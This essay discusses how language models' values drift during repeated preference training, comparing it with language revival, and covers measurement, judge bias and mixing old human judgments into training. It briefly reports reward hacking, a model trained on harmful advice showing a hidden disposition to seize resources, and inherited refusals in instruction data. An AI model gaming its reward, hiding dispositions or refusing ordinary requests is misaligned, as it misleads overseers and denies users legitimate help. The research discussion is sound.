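The number of people who can do such checking may be falling. Baker cites a Canadian survey in which young Inuit were less likely to speak Inuktitut very well in 2022 than in 2017. If young people learn from software, they could pick up its errors, just as Manx learners picked up *ny quail ben*.

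Wikipedia editors restricted some paid contributors who had used AI to translate articles into other languages, after finding invented material in the translations, according to a news report quoted in Holwerda's *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (2026). The committee's decision on Greenlandic allowed for moving any remaining articles to a site for trial projects. Neither step affects copies that developers have already made. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) adds that many people who post such translations mean well but can't check them, so the errors stay online and become training data.

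### Comparing the causes with drift in models

Each of these changes may have a counterpart in the training of language models. These parallels are inferences from how the processes work, not evidence that any particular model has drifted.

| Change in a language | Possible cause of drift in a model |
|---|---|
| English vowels and pronoun habits in Manx | Leanings that a reward model or labeling model brings from its own training |
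| *Er-ash* in place of *back* | A written principle that overrides what labelers chose |
| "Is hope with me" | Rewards for an outward sign of a good answer |
| "It isn't but John who came" | A combination of preferences that labelers never judged together |
| The extra possessive with *quail* | A faulty label or rubric that developers reuse for many rounds |
| Machine-translated Greenlandic | Unchecked model outputs in later training data |

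The *er-ash* case may be the hardest for a developer to recognize, because the change would look like progress. Suppose a company adds a principle to its constitution that the model should protect family relationships, and the labeling model starts to reject the letter to the father, which most labelers had preferred. A test against the constitution would show an improvement. Only a comparison with the labelers' choices would show that the company, like Fargher, had corrected the people it was supposed to be learning from. The company might have good reasons to correct them, but it should know that it is doing so.

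Combined preferences could go wrong in ways that are harder to notice. In answer A, the note about reconciliation was separate from the firm letter. A model could learn that labelers like both firmness and room for reconciliation, and put both into the letter, even though no labeler had approved a letter that combined them. The father would then read that his child never wants to hear from him again and hopes he'll call.

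Language revival pushes speakers toward one result less strongly than a selection loop pushes a model. Nobody optimizes Manx learners against a score. They may admire phrases that sound more Gaelic, but they adopt as many as they like, and some people refuse them. After some seventy years of misleading reference works, the traditional use of *quail* survives alongside the competing uses. By contrast, the selection loop that Ferbach and colleagues analyzed turns even a slight preference into near-unanimity if nobody mixes in the record. Revived languages are therefore a poor guide to how fast a model could drift or how much variety it would lose.

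Learners can also go back to the sources. A Manx speaker who has said *er-ash* for twenty years can search the Bible, find *back*, and decide whether to change. A model in training has only the data that developers supply for that round. Developers can mix the record of old judgments into that data, or show parts of it to a labeling model when it judges an answer. If they do neither, the old judgments have no further influence.

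Developers can undo mistakes more easily than any language community can. If they discover that the sixth round of training went wrong, they can discard it and start again from a saved copy of the fifth. Removing *er-ash* from Manx would require each of several hundred speakers to unlearn it.

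## Measuring drift from human judgments

A developer has to notice that the sixth round of training went wrong before going back to the fifth, and the change in a single round may be small. In the selection loop described earlier, the share of letters to the father rose from 60% to about 65% in the first round, and to 92% by the tenth. A useful measurement would detect the drift in the first round.

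A test has to measure both how far a model is from people and how much it has changed since the last version. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), about 1,200 simulated people, each assigned a value profile from a worldwide survey, discussed topics such as the retirement age. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2% to 7% drifted over later conversations. Comparing only the late conversations with the early ones would have missed most of the failure. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models relied on different moral concerns from a nationally representative human sample, and that more capable models differed more, so switching to a stronger model can widen the starting gap.

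### Reserving part of the record

Before training starts, the developer sets aside some requests from the record, along with everything the labelers said about them. This material has to stay out of the imitation data, the reward model and any examples shown to a labeling model, or a new version could match the labelers by remembering their judgments. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of conference papers whose results were already public. The model named the correct first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. Unpublished judgments therefore make a better test than a public dataset.

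The developer should split the record by request. If it contains six wordings of the request about the father, all six should go on the same side.

Every model version then answers the reserved requests under the same instructions and settings. One important setting is whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked unrelated questions, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needed. Kaplan detected no change when the model reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. A developer who tests only with reasoning on, but also releases the model with it off, could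 miss nearly all of the drift.

### Comparing whole distributions

Suppose 50% of labelers wanted the model to write the letter to the father, 35% wanted it to suggest a counselor, and 15% wanted it to ask a question first. A new version writes the letter 60% of the time, suggests a counselor 38% of the time, and asks a question 2% of the time. The letter is still the most common answer, so a test that compares only the most common answers would show perfect agreement, even though the share of questions fell from 15% to 2%.

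A simple measure of the gap is half the sum of the differences:

(10 + 3 + 13) / 2 = 13 percentage points

One measure of drift is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the labelers' 50–35–15 split. That split gives the developer a fixed point to measure from, though it doesn't prove that a model should answer in those proportions.

Overall averages can hide drift, as they can hide differences between two trained models. A 10-point move toward the letter for fathers and a 10-point move away from it for spouses may cancel out, so the developer should report results by topic.

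The record of human judgments usually consists of choices between two old answers, but a new version of the model writes its own. Someone therefore has to sort the old and new answers by the position they take before comparing them.

### When values change during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this sorting at many points during training. They started with 8,100 prompts from PRISM, written by people in 75 countries, and removed purely factual questions. They then sampled 50 prompts on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and family relationships.

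The researchers trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and saved copies during training. Each copy answered each of the 550 prompts five times. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. The researchers averaged these probabilities to get the model's position on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of a much larger set.

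Bhatia and colleagues then calculated how far each position moved during a stage of training and how early in the stage it neared its highest or lowest point. Most of the movement came in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate written answers. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, made the smaller Llama model 38 points more likely to take no side on immigration, and this shift happened in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, made it 15 points more likely to support immigration.

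Each dataset already leaned the same way as the models trained on it. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat answers, most were refusals, which the researchers attribute to GPT-3.5, the model that wrote them. Developers who choose such datasets to teach a model to follow instructions can unintentionally pass on an older model's reluctance to answer.

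Later training on two popular sets of preference data usually changed much less. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same position and differed in tone or length. For example, if both answers are letters to a father, a labeler's choice between them can teach a model to write better letters but not when to suggest a counselor.

To check this explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. When the supportive answer was always marked as preferred, the smaller Llama model's support for immigration rose by 53 points. Training on the same pairs with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, had almost no effect on that topic. The researchers attribute this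 to PPO's penalty on moving away from the starting model.

The paper's tables show exceptions to the finding that preference training rarely changes values. With ordinary preference data, PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points, and a third method, SimPO, raised it by 27. In one set of runs on the synthetic pairs, PPO cut support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by 53 points. These are small models, and the study measured how their values changed rather than how far those values were from people's. Developers still have good reason to run the test after every stage, and to check what positions the written examples take, since those are now largely synthetic.

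### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect the first-round shift from 60% letters to 65%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of prompts for each version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The sample size n is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470, so the developer needs about 1,500 independent prompts per model version. The 7.85 is the square of 2.8, and Kaplan uses the same rule when giving the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

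Getting independent answers is the hard part. Running 300 prompts five times each produces 1,500 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.5, the 1,500 answers provide only as much information as 500 independent ones. Rewording the prompts doesn't solve the problem. Kaplan used six versions of each question and counted them as one question.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing versions on the same prompts, which reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose 10% of prompts change from counselor to letter between versions, 5% change the other way, and the rest stay the same. The net shift is still 5 points, but about 470 prompts are enough to detect it because differences in difficulty between prompts no longer add noise.

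Few tests of values are this large. *Value Drifts* used 50 prompts per topic. With that many unpaired prompts, a developer could reliably detect a rise from 60% only if it reached about 84%. The study was more sensitive because it reused its prompts and averaged five answers to each, but it could still have missed a substantial change on a single topic.

Checking for drift too often causes false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated the common practice of repeating a significance test every time a new result arrives. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. A developer should fix the number of prompts in advance or use a method designed for continuous checking.

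### Values nobody meant to change

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on one value changes its other values. They trained eight open models on one value at a time, covering 15 values from empathy and honesty to deception and violence. For each value, they took existing preference pairs in which a language model judged that only one answer expressed it, and marked that answer as the better one. In the main tests, they also instructed the trained models to express the value they had been trained on.

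Training for one value also strengthened related ones. Training for justice increased fairness, and training for creativity increased innovation. Training for most of the values that people would call good also made models refuse harmful requests more often, but training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence or deception did. Training for each of the 15 values made the models more validating toward users, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

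The researchers compared the trained models with the originals, so some of the extra validation may come from further training on this kind of data, regardless of which value was trained. Kaplan's comparison with a model trained on correct advice avoids that problem. The labels were also uneven, with human annotators confirming the intended value in 77% of sampled answers on average but in only 38% for empathy. The models had 8 to 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

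Even so, a developer who trains a model for empathy, so that letters like the one to the father will be kinder, might also make it quicker to agree that the father is to blame. The model would still pass a test of kindness. Reserved requests should therefore cover values that the training was not meant to change, with a separate result for each. In an early run of Kaplan's, the overall score across seven traits stayed the same while two of the traits shifted.

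Testing more values produces more false alarms. With 20 separate tests at the 5% level, a developer should expect one false alarm even if the model hasn't changed. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for this if the developer includes every comparison, not just the interesting ones.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can make the same choices as people but for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short moral cases. For three of the five kinds of case, they also picked their reasons from a fixed list.

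Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of the human annotators in 88% to 89% of cases, but their reasons were less similar to people's. In one case, someone is asked whether they should be paying cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." The people and the models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people's most common verdict was "irrelevant", at 38%, while the models chose "morally wrong" more than half the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did.

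A model and its labelers can agree on an answer for different reasons, then disagree when the facts change. Suppose the labelers chose the letter because the user has a right to decide, while the model wrote it because the father had done harm. A year later the father apologizes, and the user still doesn't want to meet. The labelers' reason still fully applies, but the model's reason is weaker, so the model may start arguing for reconciliation.

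The study's human sample is small. Three people judged each case, from a pool of only five with broadly Central European backgrounds, so one person's habits could noticeably affect the results. People also disagreed with each other about reasons. On everyday moral cases, the overlap between the principles two people picked averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 between a person and a model. On excuses, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. Much of the disagreement between people and models therefore also exists among people, and the consistent shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence that models differ from people than the low overlap is.

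A developer can use the same method if the record includes the labelers' reasons. The new version of the model picks from categories that fit the labelers' explanations, and the developer compares how much the model differs from the labelers with how much the labelers differ from each other. Machidon and colleagues stress that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but users will still read that reason and may act on it.

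### Why a labeling model can't reveal a bias it shares

If the labeling model runs all of these tests, drift can look like an improvement, because training selected the answers that the labeling model scores highly. Suppose it scores suggestions of a counselor 8 out of 10 and letters 6, and training on its labels has raised the share of counselor suggestions from 40% to 55%. If the developer uses it to score the model before and after training, the average rises from 6.8 to 7.1.

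Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same for both versions of the model, unless the judge can't detect any of the change. That holds for a judge asked to report what an answer contains. But a judge that gives letters and counselor suggestions the same score will report no change however far the model shifts between them, and a judge asked which version is better will report its own preference.

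Adding AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that repeated votes add little when the errors are correlated. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), swapping one AI judge for another barely changed the results, but according to the paper, this shows only that the judges agree with each other. In Machidon and colleagues' study, the three leading models matched one another in 91% of cases, slightly more often than they matched people.

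A safer approach is to give the judge a factual question, such as "Does this answer include a letter the user can send?", and have people check a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's labels. The sample should include answers from every version, since a judge that misreads one version more often than another can create false drift. Errors that are equally common in every version don't create false drift, but they make real drift look smaller. If the judge misreads 10% of letters and 10% of counselor suggestions, a real shift from 60% to 65% shows up as 58% to 62%, and the developer needs about 2,350 prompts instead of 1,500 to detect it.

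The human sample needs to be fairly large too. When people check 100 answers and agree with the judge on 92, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, which is as large as the shift the developer is trying to detect.

### Separating noise, biased labels and changes in people

Replacing the judge can look like drift in the model being judged. Guo had several models review the same conference submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 placed 52 percentage points fewer papers on the accept side than the older Opus 4.6 did. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of old and new judges. One new version was more lenient than its predecessor, and another gave 93% of research proposals the same score. They recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on fixed items before relying on it.

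Li's solution works like the item kept unchanged in each round of human ratings. The current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of old, human-labeled answers, and if its scores change more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed. The method correctly identified an unannounced switch between two Gemini judges in all 60 trial runs. It can't detect a bias the judge had from the start, which only a comparison with people will show.

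The same idea of holding everything fixed but one thing can separate the other explanations.

| Check | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The same model answers the same prompts twice | Noise in the model's answers or the judge's labels |
| The current judge scores old, human-labeled answers again | A change in the judge |
| People and the judge label the same new answers | A bias in the judge |
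| New people judge old comparisons under the old instructions | A change in people's views, or in who was asked |
| People label answers from the old and new versions together | A change in the model |

The first check provides a baseline for interpreting the others. When Kaplan ran it on questions about self-interest, two samples from an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points, so a 3-point gap between two versions on that test would be little evidence of drift.

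Suppose 60% of the recorded human choices favored writing the letter to the father and fulfilling similar requests, but the new version does so only 50% of the time. The developer recruits new labelers and shows them the old comparisons, repeating some to account for inconsistent answers. About 390 independent comparisons are enough to detect a 10-point change. If the new labelers favor fulfilling the requests 60% of the time, the model has drifted. If they do so 50% of the time, even after the developer adjusts for age and country, people's views have probably changed, and the model matches their current views more closely than the recorded ones.

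Even that result has two possible explanations. The labelers may have changed their minds independently, or a year of reading a chatbot's advice to see a counselor may have influenced them. Comparing heavy chatbot users with people who seldom use chatbots would help show which is right, though the two groups may have disagreed about fathers to begin with.

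## Combining the record with fresh human feedback

Suppose the tests show that 60% of labelers still want the letter to the father, but the model has changed and now writes it only half the time. The developer has the record, a labeling model and some money for new human labels. They have to decide how much of the record to mix in, how far the model may move from a version they trust, which comparisons to pay people to label, and which of the model's outputs may be used to train its successor.

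### How much of the record to keep

In the selection loop, a record share of one fifth held the letters at 74%, and one half held them at 64%. Those calculations don't show whether a developer should drop old comparisons when new ones arrive, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest model answered 1,000 requests, a simulated labeler compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model. Training on the comparisons from every round so far worked clearly better than training on the newest round alone.

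Much of that advantage came from having more data. A sample the size of a single round, drawn from all the rounds, did only slightly better than the newest round. Also, the simulated labeler was a fixed reward model, so its old choices were as valid as its new ones. With real people, a developer may have to discount older judgments, but the experiment gives no reason to discard them.

A small record may have too few comparisons to make up the share a developer wants without repeating them. If a round uses 100,000 comparisons and the record holds 5,000, a share of one fifth requires using each recorded comparison four times, and a share of one half requires ten. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, found that a moderate amount of repetition worked best. Without repetition, the human labels had too little influence. With eight copies of each, they skewed the data, and the reward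 model risked learning those particular examples instead of what they had in common. A developer can avoid this much repetition by using a smaller round. With 25,000 comparisons, a share of one half needs only two or three copies of each.

### Holding the model to a trusted version

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the first section works on each answer the model writes:

adjusted reward = reward − β × log(current probability / trusted probability)

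If the trusted version writes the letter 60% of the time and the current one 90%, the natural logarithm of 90/60 is 0.41. With β at 1, each letter loses 0.41 points. Counselor suggestions have fallen from 40% to 10%, so each one gains 1.39 points, which pushes training toward bringing them back.

The penalty matters because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores with answers people don't want, gets worse as the model's answers become less like the reward model's training examples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scores can keep rising while people's real preference for the answers levels off or falls, so it recommends a final check against human judgments set aside for that purpose.

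A stronger penalty (a higher β) limits the effect of a reward model's mistake. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores counselor suggestions 0.5 higher than letters, and the trusted version writes letters 60% of the time. The trained model then writes letters 58% of the time with β at 5, 48% with β at 1, and 1% with β at 0.1.

The penalty also holds back corrections. Suppose the reward model is accurate, but the trusted version writes letters only 30% of the time when 60% of people want them. With the penalty's weight, β, at 5, the model barely moves, to 32%. It reaches 39% with β at 1 and overshoots to 96% with β at 0.1, so landing on 60% would take luck or careful tuning. And if the trusted version never asks the user a question first, no value of β will produce one, because the penalty can only rescale the frequencies of answers the model already gives, so someone has to write examples.

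Some recent training recipes, including those for the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Omitting it is less risky for mathematics than for a task like writing a letter to a father, because a program can check mathematical answers but not the letter.

The choice of trusted version matters as much as β. Wolf's team got the most robust results by restarting from the same initial model in every round. When they continued from the latest version, a model that had learned to exploit the reward model didn't recover, even with a better reward model in the next round. Blending the latest version with an earlier one helped, but didn't fix the worst cases.

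In the selection loop, each round started from the latest model, and the figure for the letters rose from 65% after one round to 92% after ten. If every round had restarted from 60%, the figure would have stayed at 65%. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* pulls its model toward a running average of the model's own past versions. This can steady training, but the average can't serve as a fixed point because it moves with the model.

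Restarting means the model has to relearn in each round whatever it got right in the last one. That extra work seems reasonable for questions of value.

### Which comparisons to send to people

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o label every comparison and trained a reward model on the results. A reward model picks up the patterns that most labels share, so a GPT-4o label is more likely to be wrong when the model's scores contradict it or barely support it. They put human labels on some of these doubtful comparisons, left out many of the others, trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

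On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy against human preferences rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%, with human labels on 6% of the comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with 7%. The researchers then trained language models on the Anthropic data with different sets of labels and measured how often each beat the starting model:

| Labels used in training | Win rate |
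|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% |
| AI labels, with 6% human labels placed at random | 52.5% |
| AI labels, with 6% human labels on likely errors | 58.1% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% |

An AI judge decided these wins, and the human labels came from existing datasets, so nobody tested the method on people answering new questions.

The method can also miss consistent biases in the labeling model's values, because it looks for labels that break that model's usual pattern. If GPT-4o nearly always preferred counseling to estrangement, the reward model would learn that preference too, and the wrong labels would look consistent. The procedure even reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the pattern, without human review, and these could include the few cases where GPT-4o had rightly chosen the letter. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample, less than 0.1% of the data, from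 the labels that look safe. This check would expose a large mismatch, but probably not a bias on one rare topic.

Bringing in other models can reveal some of these errors. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, used a small Qwen model to predict how various fictional people would choose between two answers, and asked three other models for their own predictions. If p is the small model's probability that a person picks answer A, and q is the average from the other three, then

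expected error = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Suppose the small model is 90% sure that someone wants the letter. If the others agree, the expected error is 0.09. If they put the chance at 40%, the expected error is 0.49, and the comparison is a much better use of a human label.

With true labels on 20% of the comparisons, a model trained on the mixture gained 75% to 86% of the improvement that true labels on all of them would have produced. When the true labels went to the comparisons where the small model had low confidence, the gain was only 40% to 49%, since a model can be confidently wrong. The absolute differences were small, with a lead of about half a point out of 100 over the next-best method. The people and their preferences were synthetic, and the other models could share the small model's bias.

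Ding and colleagues also let the developer give some people more weight. In one setting, doubling the weight of a random tenth of the fictional people gave that group more than a third of the human labels. The data then represented the group much better but represented everyone else worse on average. A rule for routing comparisons therefore also determines whose preferences the model gets right, even if the developer intends it only to save money.

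A developer can choose which answers to have labeled, as well as which requests. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the model wrote 16 answers to each request, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which of any two the labeler would choose. The labeler then saw the pair on which the predictions varied most. Two answers with slightly different wording would rarely qualify. A pair on which all 100 networks predicted a 55–45 split wouldn't qualify either, because the networks already agreed on how close the choice was and another label would add little. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The labeler was simulated, though, without the fatigue or changes of mind that can affect human labelers.

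How carefully people judge matters too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering preference data with language models alone raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, human judgments added 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had model-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. Such help suits questions of fact, but for the letter to the father, a note that a good answer "protects family ties" would tell labelers what to value before they had decided for themselves.

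### A budget for one million comparisons

Lambert's 2026 prices, which run above $10 for some human labels, give these totals for a million comparisons, with AI labels rounded up to one cent:

| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| AI labels only | $10,000 |
| 5% to people at $5 each, the rest to AI | about $260,000 |
| 20% to people at $5 each, the rest to AI | about $1 million |
| People only, at $1 to $10 each | $1 million to $10 million |

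In the 5% plan, 50,000 human labels cost $250,000 and 950,000 AI labels cost $9,500. Human labels make up 96% of the total cost, so cheaper AI labels would hardly change it, and the developer's most important decision is how to use the human labels.

One reasonable split is 30,000 labels for comparisons that the routing method flags, 10,000 for a random sample, and 10,000 for topics on which decent people disagree. The random sample lets the developer estimate how often the labeling model is wrong overall, to within about one percentage point. The flagged comparisons can't provide that estimate because the developer picked them for being difficult. But if one request in a thousand concerns estrangement, the random sample will include only about ten such cases. Setting aside 400 labels for estrangement costs $2,000 and narrows the margin of error on that topic to about five percentage points.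 At 400 labels per topic, the last 10,000 labels cover 25 topics.

### Updating the reward model as the trained model changes

Even well-chosen labels go out of date as the model's answers change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends updating the reward model alongside the model it trains. It also warns that the two can settle together into a new form of reward hacking, and that rewards a model generates entirely by itself often fail without outside human preference data.

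In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to update a reward model with no new labels. Their method, SAVE, adds a component that predicts the average score of the current model's answers to a request. Suppose the model writes four answers about the father. The reward model gives the two letters 2.5 and 2.3 and the two counselor suggestions 0.7 and 0.5, and the predicted average is 1.5. SAVE treats the letters as good examples and the suggestions as bad ones, and trains the reward model to push their scores further from 1.5. It skips answers too close to the average, especially early in training. The language model then trains on the updated scores and writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

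In the best case, SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% from more training on stored preference data. A language model trained with the improved reward model also did somewhat better on two tests of general instructions, both judged by an AI.

These are real gains, but SAVE adds no new information about what people want. In the example, it widens a gap that already existed in the reward model's scores. This makes the signal clearer if the letters deserved their higher scores, but makes the error larger if they didn't. The human knowledge in the experiment came from the initial reward model, one of those that Liu and colleagues had built with human-verified data. SAVE may therefore help between rounds of human labeling, but it can't replace them.

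### Which outputs the next model may learn from

Liu and colleagues had tens of millions of public comparisons, many labeled by language models. Adding 12 million of them unfiltered produced no improvement. The researchers then trained a separate reward model on human-verified comparisons alone and used it to help filter the public data. A comparison could enter the final set without relabeling if its existing label agreed with this model and at least one other judge. The final set included 26 million of the 40 million comparisons, and scores kept improving as the filtered data grew.

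Lambert likewise attributes most cases of model collapse to repetitive, unfiltered data from a single model, and recommends strong filters, several source models and some human data. On questions of value, though, a filter acts as another judge. If it keeps 90% of letters but only 75% of counselor suggestions, it pushes the model toward letters about as fast as the judge in the selection loop did. The developer can detect this by counting the positions before and after filtering, and correct it by dropping enough letters to restore the balance.

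Amery wanted to keep learners' attempts at Kaurna out of the recordings that teach the next learners. Developers can do the equivalent for a model by storing, with every answer, which model wrote it and who or what approved it. Without that information, AI-approved answers can end up in the record. If the record makes up one fifth of the mix and half of it turns out to be synthetic, its real share is one tenth.

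### Whether fresh feedback is independent

All of this assumes that new labels show what people think independently of the model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) questions that assumption. People tell a chatbot their views, the company trains the next version on them, and that version repeats the views to users, who take them as outside support and so in effect count their own opinions twice.

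In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone gets accurate but noisy evidence, and the AI and the people each give the other's reports some weight. If

number of people × AI's weight on each person × each person's weight on the AI

is more than 1, the group converges on a wrong answer and grows ever more certain of it. With 100 people, weights just above one tenth are enough. No true number exists for whether to write to a father, so only part of this result carries over: agreement can grow without any new reason for it.

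The researchers also simulated 100 people with copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, giving them opinions from a Reddit debating forum on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy acted as an authority that summarized everyone's views and reported them back. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. But the setup makes that outcome likely, because every simulated person was the same model, the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority, and none of them received new evidence.

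The real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 WildChat conversations over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured their diversity. Each of the three times the site switched to a newer GPT version, the trend in diversity turned downward on the paper's main measure.

These results don't establish cause and effect. The method assumes that nothing else relevant changed abruptly on those dates, but a new version changes many things at once. If it refused more political questions, for example, people might send fewer kinds of political messages without changing their minds. Other measures gave mixed results for one of the three switches. Over the whole year, value-related diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures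 fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and call for randomized experiments.

The loop is plausible but unproven. Developers should still guard against it, because even modest deference would distort the labels. Suppose 60% of people would choose the letter on their own, but labelers adopt a chatbot's recommendation in 30% of cases, and the chatbot always recommends a counselor. Then only 42% of the new labels (70% of 60%) would favor the letter. The labeling model would also appear to agree with people more than it really does.

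The precautions take little effort. Labelers can write down what they would want before they see any model's answer, and work without AI assistants on questions of value. The comparison with people who seldom use chatbots also helps. If those people still choose the letter 60% of the time, the 42% figure reflects the chatbot's influence more than people's views about fathers.

### When no fresh feedback is available

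A developer shouldn't expect a model to agree more with people after training on its own judgments without new human labels. When Xu and colleagues ran their procedure with no human labels, five rounds raised accuracy on the Anthropic data from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels, five rounds raised it to 87.7%.

Besides training on the record, a developer can use it to guide new labels. For each new comparison, Liu and colleagues retrieved similar human-labeled ones and showed them to the labeling models as examples. The resulting reward model scored 0.9 points higher than one trained on labels made without these examples. A developer can also have models from different families judge each comparison and discard any on which they disagree. The model being trained then gets no new labels on those questions that could pull it away from the trusted version, which was at least shaped by human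 judgment. Each round should also start from that version so that drift doesn't carry over from one round to the next.

The developer can also stop training the model on questions of value, but that isn't enough by itself, because training for something else can shift values too. Arora and colleagues found that training models for creativity made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The developer can still use the reserved part of the record to detect such a shift, then discard that round of training, without collecting new human feedback.

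## Judging new cases and changes in people's values

Discarding a round of training leaves a model's values as they were before that round. That isn't enough when the record of human judgments doesn't cover a request, or when people's values have changed since those judgments were recorded.

Suppose the father still sends a message every Sunday, and the user asks an AI assistant to answer him automatically, in the user's own style and without telling him. Labelers who compared letters a few years ago never saw a request like this, so the developer has to extend their judgments to it. Those judgments cover the original request for a letter well, but they may be out of date. If 60% of people wanted the letter then and only 40% do now, the developer couldn't discover that change by reasoning from the old judgments.

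### Deliberate additions to Kaurna

About 3,000 Kaurna words survive in the old sources, and none of them means "telephone". The modern word, *warraityati*, means roughly "voice-sending thing". Amery considers this word and *mukarntu*, "computer", unproblematic as long as they follow the documented ways of forming words. Rejecting such words because Kaurna speakers never had computers or televisions, as some people do, would mean nobody could use the language to talk about anything newer than the missionaries' time.

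Other gaps exist only because nobody wrote the word down. Kaurna presumably had a word for platypuses, since they lived on the Adelaide Plains, but revivalists now have to use *kauwirlta*, from the words for "water" and "possum". A speaker in 1840 could have supplied the original word for a platypus, but not a word for a telephone. The record of human judgments has both kinds of gap. Labelers would have had an opinion about declining the father's invitation if anyone had asked them, but they may have had none about an assistant that answers him every Sunday.

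A recorded word can also mislead people who apply it to new kinds of cases. The translators of a children's song about opening and closing the hands used a verb that the missionaries had translated as "to open". The translators didn't know that the verb contains the word for "mouth", so it may suit a tin or a letter but probably not a hand. A labeling model could make a similar mistake if it took the word "helpful" from judgments of letters that users read before sending and applied it to messages that users never see.

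In 1996 Amery introduced a base-10 number system for Kaurna that was not in the corpus. Its roots did come from the corpus, from the names that Kaurna people gave children according to birth order and from words such as "heap" and "multitude". Kaurna Elders readily accepted the system, though Amery knew that it brought in a different way of thinking about the world as well as some new words.

The boldest change was to the grammar. Kaurna has an ending, the ergative, that marks whoever does something to someone or something else. The singular pronouns have their own ergative forms, but the sources show none for "we" or "they", and no difference between "we" and "us". Word order is also free, so *ngadli naki parna* could presumably mean either "we two saw them" or "they saw us two". Amery suggests that context usually made the meaning clear in conversation. After long discussions with leading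 Kaurna people, the revivalists extended the ergative ending to these pronouns. *Ngadlidlu parna naki* now means only "we two saw them", and *parnarlu ngadli naki* means only "they saw us two".

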